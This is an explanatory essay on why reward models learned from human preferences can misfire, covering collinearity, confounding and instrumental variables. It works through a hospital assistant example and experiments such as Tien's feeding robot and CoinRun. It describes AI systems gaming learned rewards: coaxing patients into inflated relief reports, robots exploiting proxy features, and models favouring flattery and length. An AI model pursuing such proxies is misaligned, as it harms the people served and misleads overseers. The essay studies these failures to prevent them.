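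Jacob Marschak applied this reasoning to economic policy in 1953. In an example that Heckman recounts, a government plans to tax a good for the first time. In every earlier record, the price buyers pay equals the price sellers receive, so past data cannot directly show what happens when the two differ, as they will under the tax. Forecasting the tax's effect requires one equation for how buyers respond to the price they pay and another for how sellers respond to the price they receive. Marschak also noticed that many decisions require less information. If a government has used a policy before in similar conditions, it can look up what happened. Someone who wants to know only how an imposed price would affect consumers needs only the demand equation.

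A policy may also change how people behave. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that economic models are built from people's decision rules, and that people revise these rules when policy changes. In one of his examples, output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose each unexpected point of inflation adds half a point to output, and people expect 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is one point above normal. While expectations stay at 2 per cent, inflation and unexpected inflation rise and fall together, and an economist who relates output to inflation finds a stable slope of one half. If a government relies on this slope and keeps inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect 4 per cent and output returns to normal.

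Lucas concluded that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies, a point economists now call the Lucas critique. Heckman describes the evidence that policy changes really caused the instability of the models of that period as mixed at best. But the argument requires only that policy changes could cause such instability, which is easy to imagine on a ward. If the assistant leaves as soon as a patient reports relief, lonely patients will learn to report less relief.

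### How a search finds the exceptions

A system that picks the option with the highest learned score can break the relation even if no patient changes their habits, because some of its options may combine features in ways that never occurred in the training data.

Suppose that only relief matters, so the true weights are (1, 0), while the learned weights are (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to one, so they fit the hospital's records equally well. The assistant can bring about either of two outcomes. In A, the pain eases by one point and the patient reports one point of relief. In B, the pain hardly eases, but the assistant coaxes the patient into reporting three points.

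| Outcome | Relief | Reported relief | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The assistant picks B and loses 0.8 of true value. Its model rates A correctly but overrates B by 1.4. The error formula gives this figure as the excess weight on report (0.5) times B's departure from the old relation (2.8).

A forecaster who came across B by chance would make one bad prediction. The search makes B more likely to happen because it selects outcomes with high learned scores, and the learned score equals the true value plus $t$ times the departure. When $t$ is positive, exaggerated reports raise an outcome's learned score.

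The harm depends partly on how easily the assistant can move the proxy. Suppose an hour of care eases a patient's pain by one point, which she reports, and an hour of coaxing lowers the pain she reports by three points without easing it. If the weights on actual and reported relief add up to one, care scores 1 per hour and coaxing scores three times the weight on reported relief. Coaxing wins if that weight exceeds one third. An assistant with three free hours would then spend all of them on coaxing, and the patient would be in as much pain as before. If coaxing lowered her reported pain by five points an hour, a weight just above one fifth would be enough. A fairly small error in the weights can therefore eliminate all of the achievable value.

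### Three simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic test of what happens when a system optimises a reward learned from preferences. It uses three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to compute preferences between recorded attempts. They then fitted a small neural network to 52,326 comparisons. The attempts came from a skilled robot with some of its actions replaced by random ones, so they ranged from good to very poor.

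They then trained one robot by trial and error to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

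In every task, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one (277 against 124 in Feeding, for example). The search had therefore found behaviour that earned a high learned reward, and the failures were not due to insufficient training.

The Feeding robot sometimes moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but one of the network's inputs was the signed difference between their positions, taken here as positive in front of the mouth. In front of the mouth, the signed difference equals the distance, so reducing one reduces the other. Twenty centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20, lower than at the mouth itself. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, so the comparisons contained little evidence against rewarding ever lower differences,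 and the robot obtained a higher score by carrying the spoon past the mouth.

In Reacher, states in which the arm moved fast were slightly more likely to have a high true reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. Trained on this reward, the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any recorded attempt. At that speed, even a small weight outweighed everything else in the reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs, including speed, greatly improved the robot's performance. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs to know.

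Test accuracy was a poor guide to how well the robots would perform. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated raters less consistent, accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance collapsed. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and scored 98.5 per cent. Penalising the robot for straying from the recorded states made performance even worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty as well.

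These success rates do not show how often such failures occur in general, because Tien and colleagues selected the three tasks for showing the problem, and none of the preferences came from humans. But the experiment does show that a reward model can predict choices almost perfectly and still be unsafe to maximise.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can arise when developers specify the reward correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

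*CoinRun* (2023) states the ambiguity formally. On the training levels, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are the same function, so the best strategy for one is also the best for the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would instead fall into a pit. In the hospital example, the corresponding failure is an assistant that becomes very good at obtaining cheerful reports.

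Different parts of one system can resolve the ambiguity differently. In the CoinRun agent, the network that chose actions learned to go right, while the critic, a network that estimated future points, learned to value the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest at that wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the position that the critic rated highest.

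Tien's robots maximised a reward that the network had learned wrongly from preferences. The CoinRun agent received the right reward throughout, but its training never required it to tell the coin from the end of the level. A developer who learns a reward from preferences and then trains a system on it risks both errors, and fixing the reward model removes only the first.

### Tests on language models

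The experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following described earlier found the same pattern in reward models for text, where the damage appeared mainly when the correlation reversed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a similar design to study a remedy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the sentiment of texts in which an irrelevant cue about ambiance was correlated with sentiment. They then tested it on texts where the correlation was reversed, and compared it with a model trained on uncorrelated data. Their proposed remedy is to tell the model during training to rely on the cue, in the hope that it will not do so once the instruction is removed.

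Both experiments change the test data by hand, so they measure how a model predicts when the old relation no longer holds, but not the effect of searching for such cases. On that effect, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models favour keywords, flattery or length regardless of quality, and that language models trained on such rewards pursue these proxies rather than what people prefer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds formatting to these proxies, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also uses length as its main example. The problem persists with newer methods, and *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) proposes another way to reduce spurious correlations in preference optimisation.

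A reward model's preference for long answers is limited evidence about collinearity because it could have different causes. Length and quality may have occurred together in the training data, so that the model could not separate them, or raters may have chosen long answers because they liked detail or were in a hurry. In the second case the weight on length correctly describes the raters' choices, and the problem is what influenced those choices. The robot and CoinRun experiments are more informative because the researchers knew the true reward.

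### Does an imperfect correlation remove the danger?

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so unlimited data would usually identify the weights, and the harm described above may be limited to artificial examples. The CoinRun results give this objection some support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere.

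Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then at random places in a region around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was a useful step towards opening chests, though never equivalent to it. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

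There doesn't seem to be a simple threshold for how many exceptions are enough. This may be partly because the CoinRun agent acted during its training. If it ran past a misplaced coin, it missed the 10 points, and training could correct its behaviour. A reward model that developers fit once and then leave unchanged gets no such correction. When a robot carries the spoon behind the patient's head, the learned reward gives that movement a high score.

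A search also magnifies errors that were too small to notice in the training data. In the earlier example of effusive thanks, the bias raised the fitted weight on report by 0.5 but changed a typical reward by only 0.05. If the assistant finds a way to make a patient report eight points more relief than she feels, this bias adds four points to the score. With a million ratings, random error in the weight would add only about 0.08 points.

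### When the ambiguity is harmless

Undetermined weights do no harm to a decision if the same action is best under every pair of weights in the identified set. Suppose the assistant can choose between outcome A and a better dose, C, which eases the pain by two points and leads the patient to report 2.5. C scores higher than A under any two non-negative weights that add up to one, so the hospital can buy the better dose without settling whether relief or report matters.

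With two features this is easy to check. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, an outcome's score is $(1-w_2)x_1 + w_2x_2$, which changes linearly as $w_2$ goes from zero to one. An action that scores highest at both ends therefore scores highest everywhere between them, so the hospital only needs to check whether the same action is best when relief alone counts and when report alone counts. A and B fail this check, because A scores higher when the weight on report is below two sevenths and B scores higher when it is above.

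The check assumes that neither weight is negative, which the comparisons do not establish. Weights of 4 and −3 also add up to one and fit the hospital's records perfectly, but they give C a score of 0.5 and A a score of 1. Few people would object to ruling out these weights here, since hardly anyone thinks that a patient's report of relief makes her afternoon worse.

Even when the two ends disagree, the loss may be small. Suppose relief and reported relief are jointly normal across the outcomes the assistant could bring about, with correlation $\rho$. If the assistant always picks the outcome with the highest reported relief, it achieves on average a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement in relief, over a typical outcome, that it could have achieved by choosing on relief directly. The value of $\rho$ depends on the assistant's options. An assistant that can only adjust doses might face options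 correlated at 0.99 and lose 1 per cent of the possible improvement. If the hospital then lets the same assistant talk to patients about their pain scores, the correlation might drop to 0.2, and the assistant would lose 80 per cent with the same reward model.

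## Confounding: causes of ratings that lie outside the comparison

When relief and report always occur together, the hospital can see from its records that the data don't determine their separate weights. Confounding is harder to notice because the ratings yield a single estimate of the weight, which is wrong even though its standard error shrinks as ratings accumulate.

Suppose the patients' relatives do the rating, and the hospital wants to know how strongly the number of check-ins by nurses affects their ratings. Anxious relatives ask nurses to look in more often, and they also like check-ins more than other people do. Anxiety is therefore a confounder. It affects both the number of check-ins and the ratings, so the link between the two reflects the influence of anxiety as well as the direct effect of check-ins.

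Suppose one relative in five is anxious. When two afternoons differ by one check-in, 90 per cent of the anxious relatives and 30 per cent of the others pick the one with the extra check-in. If every relative judged such a pair, 42 per cent would pick the extra check-in (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). But check-ins vary mostly where relatives have asked for them. If anxious relatives supply 80 per cent of these pairs, the hospital sees the extra check-in chosen 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that figure gives an extra check-in a weight of about 1.27, whereas the whole population's choices would have given about −0.32.

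### Omitted-variable bias

The confounder can also be a feature of the outcome that the hospital fails to record. Nurses who consult a patient about her treatment stay longer at the bedside. For this example, let $x_1$ be the length of the visit in tens of minutes, which the hospital records, and $x_2$ the degree of consultation on a ten-point scale, which it does not. Measure both from their averages, so that no constants are needed. The value of an afternoon is

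$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Longer visits tend to include more consultation, so write

$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + e$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the omitted feature on the included one and $e$ is the part of consultation that visit length does not predict. By construction, $e$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$. Substituting gives

$$r = (w_1 + w_2\delta)\,x_1 + w_2e$$

A regression of the ratings on visit length alone therefore returns $w_1 + w_2\delta$. The term $w_2\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the omitted feature doesn't affect the ratings ($w_2 = 0$) or has no linear relation to visit length ($\delta = 0$).

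Suppose nobody values a long visit for its own sake, so $w_1 = 0$. Suppose also that each point of consultation is worth one, and that every ten extra minutes comes with 0.8 more points of consultation. The learned weight on visit length is then $0 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. An assistant that maximises this reward would keep nurses at the bedside whether or not they consulted anyone.

This is the same algebra that produced $w_1 + \varphi w_2$ for relief and report, with $e$ added. Because $e$ varies, a hospital that started recording consultation could separate the two weights, which it could never do for relief and report.

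The formula is exact for numerical ratings but approximate for choices. In logistic models, an omitted variable changes the other weights even when it is unrelated to the included features (Mood, 2010, *Logistic Regression*), and the change is towards zero (Cramer, *Robustness of Logit Analysis*). A standard approximation multiplies the remaining weights by $\sqrt{3.29/(3.29+V)}$, where $V$ is the variance that the omitted part adds to the reward gap. With $V = 1$ the factor is 0.88, and the 0.8 above becomes about 0.70.

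This shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, just as a steady level of carelessness among raters doesn't. But it can mislead a developer who compares weights between groups of raters, since one group's weights may be smaller only because the model omits more of the causes of that group's ratings.

### Why something relevant is usually missing

Developers use preference learning largely because nobody can write down everything that matters in an outcome. If a model's list of features leaves out a morally relevant one, the omission will bias the weights on the listed features that accompany it. To rule this out, a developer would have to know that every missing feature is either irrelevant or unrelated to the listed ones, but someone who knew that much about the missing features could have listed them.

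A reward model that reads the whole text can still be confounded. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, point out that any feature of a text that could confound another is in the text, so a researcher who thinks of it can measure it and adjust for it. But researchers may not think of every such feature. A network can find features that no researcher named, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that its internal representation must then capture every feature that influences the reward and exclude those that merely accompany them. Some relevant facts, such as whether the patient's pain really eased, are not in the text at all.

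Even specialists who write texts for experiments find confounding hard to avoid. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, all from two leading political science journals. In about two thirds of the survey experiments, another feature of the text could have confounded the effect of the feature being studied.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that assigning texts to readers at random removes all confounding from outside the text, because nothing about the readers then influences what they read. Confounding between features inside the text remains. Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for political advertisements that researchers assign to voters at random. In their example, negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements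 discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others, and advertisements that discuss policy are associated with higher turnout. Simply comparing turnout between the two groups of voters therefore overstates the drop, at 10.7 points.

If an analyst cannot measure the omitted feature, she may still be able to limit the damage it could do. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show for a wide class of models that a judgement about the greatest explanatory power the omitted variables could have is enough to bound the bias. In the linear case with one included feature, the reasoning is short. The slope $\delta$ equals $\rho s_2/s_1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations, so

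$$w_2\delta = \rho\,\frac{w_2s_2}{s_1}$$

Suppose visit length has a standard deviation of 1. If the omitted features' combined effect on the ratings has a standard deviation of at most 1, and its correlation with visit length is between -0.3 and 0.3, the learned weight is off by at most 0.3. A learned weight of 0.8 then implies a true weight between 0.5 and 1.1. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, and uses the strength of the omitted variables to bound worst-case performance in new conditions.

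Such bounds are most convincing when the analyst has a specific confounder in mind. It is much harder to judge how important a moral consideration could be if nobody has thought of it yet.

### When people write the prompts they rate

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the general problem in terms of potential outcomes. $L(q; a, b)$ is the choice a person would make if shown prompt $q$ with answers $a$ and $b$, coded as 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Each person has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, but the developer sees only the choices for the few combinations that person was shown.

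Let $Q$, $A$ and $B$ be the prompt and answers a person received and $L$ the recorded choice. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(q;a,b)] = \mathbb{E}[L(q;a,b)\mid Q=q, A=a, B=b]$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[L(q;a,b)]} = \mathbb{E}[L\mid Q=q, A=a, B=b]$$

The left-hand side is how often people in general would choose $a$ if they received this combination, and the last expression is how often the people who received it chose $a$. The three conditions for causal inference from choices justify these steps. The first equality requires unconfoundedness, the absence of hidden factors, so that the people who receive a combination are typical of everyone else in their potential choices. The second requires the recorded choice to match the potential one. Without overlap, the last expression is undefined.

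Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts, which is how developers often collect preferences. A user's aims influence her question, which influences the features of the answers, but her aims also influence which answer she chooses. For example, a medical expert may ask questions that elicit jargon and also prefer answers that contain it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) tests whether people's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predict the topics they discuss with language models. In the study, 1,500 people from 75 countries chose their own topics in 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. About 11 per cent of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 per cent. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and participants from the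 United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

Kirk and colleagues recognise that conversation topic confounds comparisons between models. If men ask more about aliens and one model answers those questions poorly, men will appear to dislike that model. Topic clearly affected the ratings, since zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in those with no set theme, while claude-2 did the reverse. To reduce the problem, they compared models only on a subset of the data in which each participant had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

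### An experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such confounding harms reward models. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters compared pairs of chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons the raters picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. Raters judging helpfulness mostly wrote prompts asking for assistance, while those judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

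*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had extended the dataset with synthetic labels for the choice a rater with the other aim would have made. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the share of matches ranging from 50 per cent, where the rater's aim does not predict the type of prompt, to 100 per cent, as in the original data.

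Three kinds of reward model were trained on text representations from Llama-3-8B. Each received the rater's aim but no label for the type of prompt.

- The base model is a single network that takes the aim as one more input.
- The multihead model has a shared network that converts the text into internal features, and two separate output networks that score those features, one for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds to the multihead design a further network that tries to guess the rater's aim from the internal features. Training pushes the shared network to make these guesses fail. Since aim and prompt type usually match, this encourages it to discard information about the type of prompt.

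The researchers then tested the models on new pairs. The first three numeric columns below give accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a helpfulness rater judging answers to a harmful prompt.

| Matches in training | Base, mismatched pairs | Multihead, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
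| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When prompt type and aim always matched in the training data, all three models scored just below 55 per cent on mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50. The same models scored between 64 and 68 per cent on matched pairs, so the failure would again not show up in a test on pairs like those in the training data.

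The adversarial design helped most at 80 per cent, where it beat the base model by 4.6 points on mismatched pairs. That training set contained about 6,000 mismatched pairs, and the design made better use of them than the base model did. At 100 per cent, the training set contained no mismatched pairs, and the design did slightly worse than the base model.

No change of architecture could have supplied the missing information, because the training set contained no choices by helpfulness raters about harmful prompts. Such a rater might want a full answer to a dangerous question or prefer a refusal, and both possibilities fit the data equally well. Refusals probably occur mostly in answers to harmful prompts, so discarding information about the type of prompt may also discard information about whether an answer is a refusal, which surely matters to someone who wants help.

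The exact figures warrant some caution because the mismatched labels are synthetic, so accuracy on them measures agreement with simulated raters. The experiment was also easier than real preference learning in one respect, because the models were given every rater's aim.

### When adjusting for a confounder works

Adjustment means making estimates within groups of similar raters and then averaging them. If the hospital recorded which relatives were anxious, it could estimate the percentage for each group (90 and 30), weight the two by the groups' shares of all relatives, and recover the correct 42 per cent. This works only if the hospital measured the confounder, each group judged every relevant combination of features, and nothing else within a group influenced both which pairs relatives judged and what they chose.

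Ordinary preference data often don't record the causes of ratings that lie outside the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers pool raters' choices anonymously, so the data don't even include raters' identities. Kirk and colleagues linked each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, but age and religion are only rough guides to what someone wanted from a particular conversation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons, or inferring their aims from earlier interactions.

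Some influences on ratings are even harder to record. They may not be confounders in the strict sense, because they may not affect which features appear, but they too produce definite and misleading weights. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in judgement that depend on the rater's condition at the time. Unlike random carelessness, these shifts have a consistent direction for certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions may share them, so a Bradley-Terry model is likely to treat them as preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that if raters favour answers that agree with the user's stance, the learned reward will too.

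Records of behaviour can also reflect more than what users like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies signals such as copying an answer, which happens only if the user likes the answer and also bothers to copy it. If 60 per cent of users like a factual answer and 60 per cent like a conversational one, but half of the satisfied users copy the factual answer and a tenth copy the conversational one, the copying rates are 30 and 6 per cent. A developer who reads these rates as preferences will conclude that users like the factual answer five times as much.

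A user's bias can be impossible to detect from their choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but misperceives some results at a fixed rate. For example, if a relative mistakes half of all failed treatments for successes, a treatment that works 40 per cent of the time will seem to her to work 70 per cent of the time. She will then choose exactly as an unbiased relative would if the treatment worked 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart, however long the record. It remains an open question whether the same is true of confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes.

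Researchers disagree about how often overlap fails. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that such failures are unlikely to be a practical obstacle, partly because developers often fine-tune the language model on the relevant kind of text first. That seems reasonable for texts as a whole, since a language model gives almost any sentence some chance of appearing. But adjustment requires overlap within each group of raters, and a combination with a one-in-a-billion chance will be absent from any real dataset. The PRISM data are fairly encouraging. When Kirk and colleagues grouped very similar prompts, 84 per cent of these prompt groups were at least as demographically diverse as expected under random sampling. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, there is no overlap because prompt type and aim coincide completely.

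Measuring a confounder doesn't always solve the problem. In HH-RLHF, the developer knows every rater's aim, but aim and prompt type are perfectly collinear, so the developer cannot tell from the data how much each affects a choice. Adjusting for the confounder then leaves the answer undetermined instead of wrong. This is still an improvement, because the developer at least knows which choices are missing from the data.

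### Raters who want different things

Raters can also disagree without any confounding. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any information that affects ratings but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes confounders such as the relatives' anxiety, but also differences in taste that don't affect what each rater sees.

Their main theorem concerns the second kind, because it assumes that raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random. If a developer pools the raters' choices, and has unlimited data and a reward model that can take any form, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others.

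The result can differ sharply from what is best on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that they make up 80 per cent of users and each lose one point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain ten. Mentioning it is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points on average, but 80 per cent of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

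More careful sampling of the same users would not change this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data on every pair. In the example, if the grant information were worth two points to low-income students instead of ten, the average would drop to −0.4, but every student would still make the same choice, so the comparisons would be identical.

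Confounding and disagreement therefore call for different responses. In the example of the anxious relatives, the hospital had the wrong figure for how many people want an extra check-in, and reweighting the groups corrected it. In the Pell Grant example, the figure of 80 per cent is right, but someone still has to decide how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, and the choices don't contain the information needed to decide that.

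Holding the prompt fixed can separate raters' disagreements from differences in what they ask about. If two groups of raters appear to differ only because they ask about different things, the difference should vanish when they judge answers to the same question. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts that all asked whether God exists, written by seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Across such clusters, people's preferences still differed, so their choice of topics could not explain all of their disagreement. Assigning prompts at random would also keep raters' aims from influencing the prompts while leaving their disagreements in place, and it can provide an instrument.

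## Instruments: outside variation that shifts one feature

The relatives' anxiety confounds the link between check-ins and ratings. Suppose the hospital flips a coin for each patient every day and, on heads, sends the nurse a reminder to check in. The coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's anxiety, so if ratings differ between days with and without a reminder, the reminder must have caused the difference.

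The coin is an instrument, a source of variation that meets three conditions:

- It shifts the feature (relevance).
- It is as good as random, so it is unrelated to any confounder (independence).
- It affects the rating only through that feature (exclusion).

The hospital can check relevance by counting check-ins. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) points out that data cannot establish the other two conditions, independence and exclusion, without further assumptions. The coin guarantees independence here, but exclusion could still fail, for example if reminded nurses arrive in a hurry and treat the patient differently as a result.

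To see how an instrument works, suppose relatives score each afternoon on a numerical scale and each check-in adds 0.2 to the score. One relative in five is anxious. Anxious relatives get two more check-ins than the others and score every afternoon two points lower. If check-ins have a variance of 1, their covariance with anxiety is 0.32, and an ordinary regression of scores on check-ins gives

$$0.2 + \frac{-2\times 0.32}{1} = -0.44$$

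The hospital would conclude that check-ins make afternoons worse. Now compare the days by coin flip. Without a reminder, patients get 3.4 check-ins on average and the mean score is 6.0. With a reminder, the figures are 3.9 and 6.1. The Wald estimator divides the difference in scores by the difference in the feature:

$$\hat w = \frac{\bar y_{\text{heads}}-\bar y_{\text{tails}}}{\bar x_{\text{heads}}-\bar x_{\text{tails}}} = \frac{6.1-6.0}{3.9-3.4} = 0.2$$

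This is the true weight, because anxious relatives make up a fifth of both groups. Their severity lowers both averages by 0.4, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

Two-stage least squares extends the method to several instruments and features. The first stage predicts each feature from the instruments. The second stage regresses the ratings on those predictions, which contain only the variation that the instruments caused. With one coin, the predictions are 3.4 and 3.9, and the slope is again 0.2. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) note in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* that if the instruments are equal-sized groups from randomised experiments, the second stage regresses each group's average outcome on its average features. An analyst can therefore reuse old experiments without the individual records.

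### When raters choose instead of scoring

When a relative compares two records, the relative's general severity cancels without an instrument, but omitted features of the records don't, and neither do tastes that vary with what people see. An instrument for comparisons must also shift the difference between the two records, for example by reminding the nurse on only one of the two afternoons.

The Wald estimator then gives a change in probability instead of a weight. Suppose check-ins have a weight of 0.2 and a reminder adds 0.5 check-ins to record A, so its reward rises by 0.1. If the votes were evenly split before the reminder, A's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, or 5 points per check-in. If A already had 83 per cent, the same reminder adds only about 1.4 points, or 2.7 per check-in, even though the weight is the same.

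Putting first-stage predictions into a logistic regression does not solve this, because the average of a curved function generally differs from the function's value at the average input. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* that a curved relationship calls for the feature's whole distribution at each value of the instrument. They also assume that the hidden influence adds directly to the outcome, and note that without this assumption an analyst can only bound the effect. The assumption fails in the Bradley-Terry model because hidden influences act inside the logistic function. An analyst can settle for estimating changes in probability, or can add the first stage's prediction errors to the logistic regression as another feature. The second option requires assumptions about how those errors relate to the hidden influence.

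### Why instruments do not cure collinearity

Instruments cure confounding. They do not by themselves cure collinearity. Suppose a lottery decides which patients get a new painkiller. The painkiller raises both relief and reported relief by two points, and the rating by two. If it affects the rating only through these two features, then

$$2w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$$

and the hospital learns that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The lottery has removed every confounder, but the split between relief and report is as uncertain as before.

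To find the split, the hospital needs another instrument that moves the two features in a different proportion. Suppose a second lottery assigns a dose that takes effect after the nurse's last question about pain that day. This dose raises relief by one point, leaves reported relief unchanged and raises the rating by 0.8. Then $w_1 = 0.8$, and the first equation gives $w_2 = 0.2$.

In general, if instrument $j$ raises the two features by $a_j$ and $b_j$ and the rating by $c_j$, it supplies one equation:

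$$a_jw_1 + b_jw_2 = c_j$$

Two such equations have exactly one solution if and only if $a_1b_2 \neq a_2b_1$, which is the rank condition for two features. For more features, Peysakhovich and Eckles require at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments must cause independent variation in every feature. A third lottery for a half-strength version of the painkiller would not help, because it would raise both features and the rating by one each, which repeats the first equation.

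If reported relief equals $\varphi$ times relief in every record, then $b_j = \varphi a_j$ for every possible instrument. Every instrument then gives the same equation up to scale, so none can serve as the second. The late-acting dose works because it creates records in which reported relief is not $\varphi$ times relief. Without confounding, ordinary regression on those records would also separate the weights.

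Instruments that shift the features in nearly the same proportions cause the same problem as near collinearity. Suppose the second lottery had raised relief by 1 and reported relief by 0.9. With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rating should rise by 0.98. If sampling error made the measured rise 0.96, the hospital would calculate weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

A related problem can stay hidden when a developer treats several features as one. Tsao and colleagues study composite treatments such as education, whose components may affect income differently. If the instrument shifts component $j$ by $\delta_j$, the component has an effect of $\beta_j$ on the outcome, and it enters the composite with coefficient $\alpha_j$, the instrument recovers

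$$\frac{\sum_j \beta_j\delta_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j\delta_j}$$

Suppose a developer measures "helpfulness" as accuracy plus detail, and raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.2. If an instrument raises accuracy by 0.9 and detail by 0.1, the estimated weight on helpfulness is 0.92. If it instead raises accuracy by 0.1 and detail by 0.9, the estimate is 0.28. Either estimate predicts the effect of a later change only if that change moves accuracy and detail in the same proportion as the instrument did, which Tsao and colleagues consider implausible in practice. It seems especially implausible for a system trained to maximise helpfulness, since the system will probably raise whichever component is easier to raise.

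### Candidates in preference data

Developers already randomise several parts of preference collection, or could easily do so. Independence is therefore seldom the difficulty.

| Source of variation | Does it shift the feature? | Is it random? | Does it affect ratings only through that feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned prompts | Usually | Yes | Rarely, because the prompt also changes what raters want |
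| Random choice of the model that answers | Yes, if the models differ in that feature | Yes | Rarely, because models differ in many ways |
| Random changes of style | Yes, if the rewriting works | Yes | Only if the rewriting changes nothing else that raters notice |
| Random assignment of raters | No | Yes | The question does not arise |

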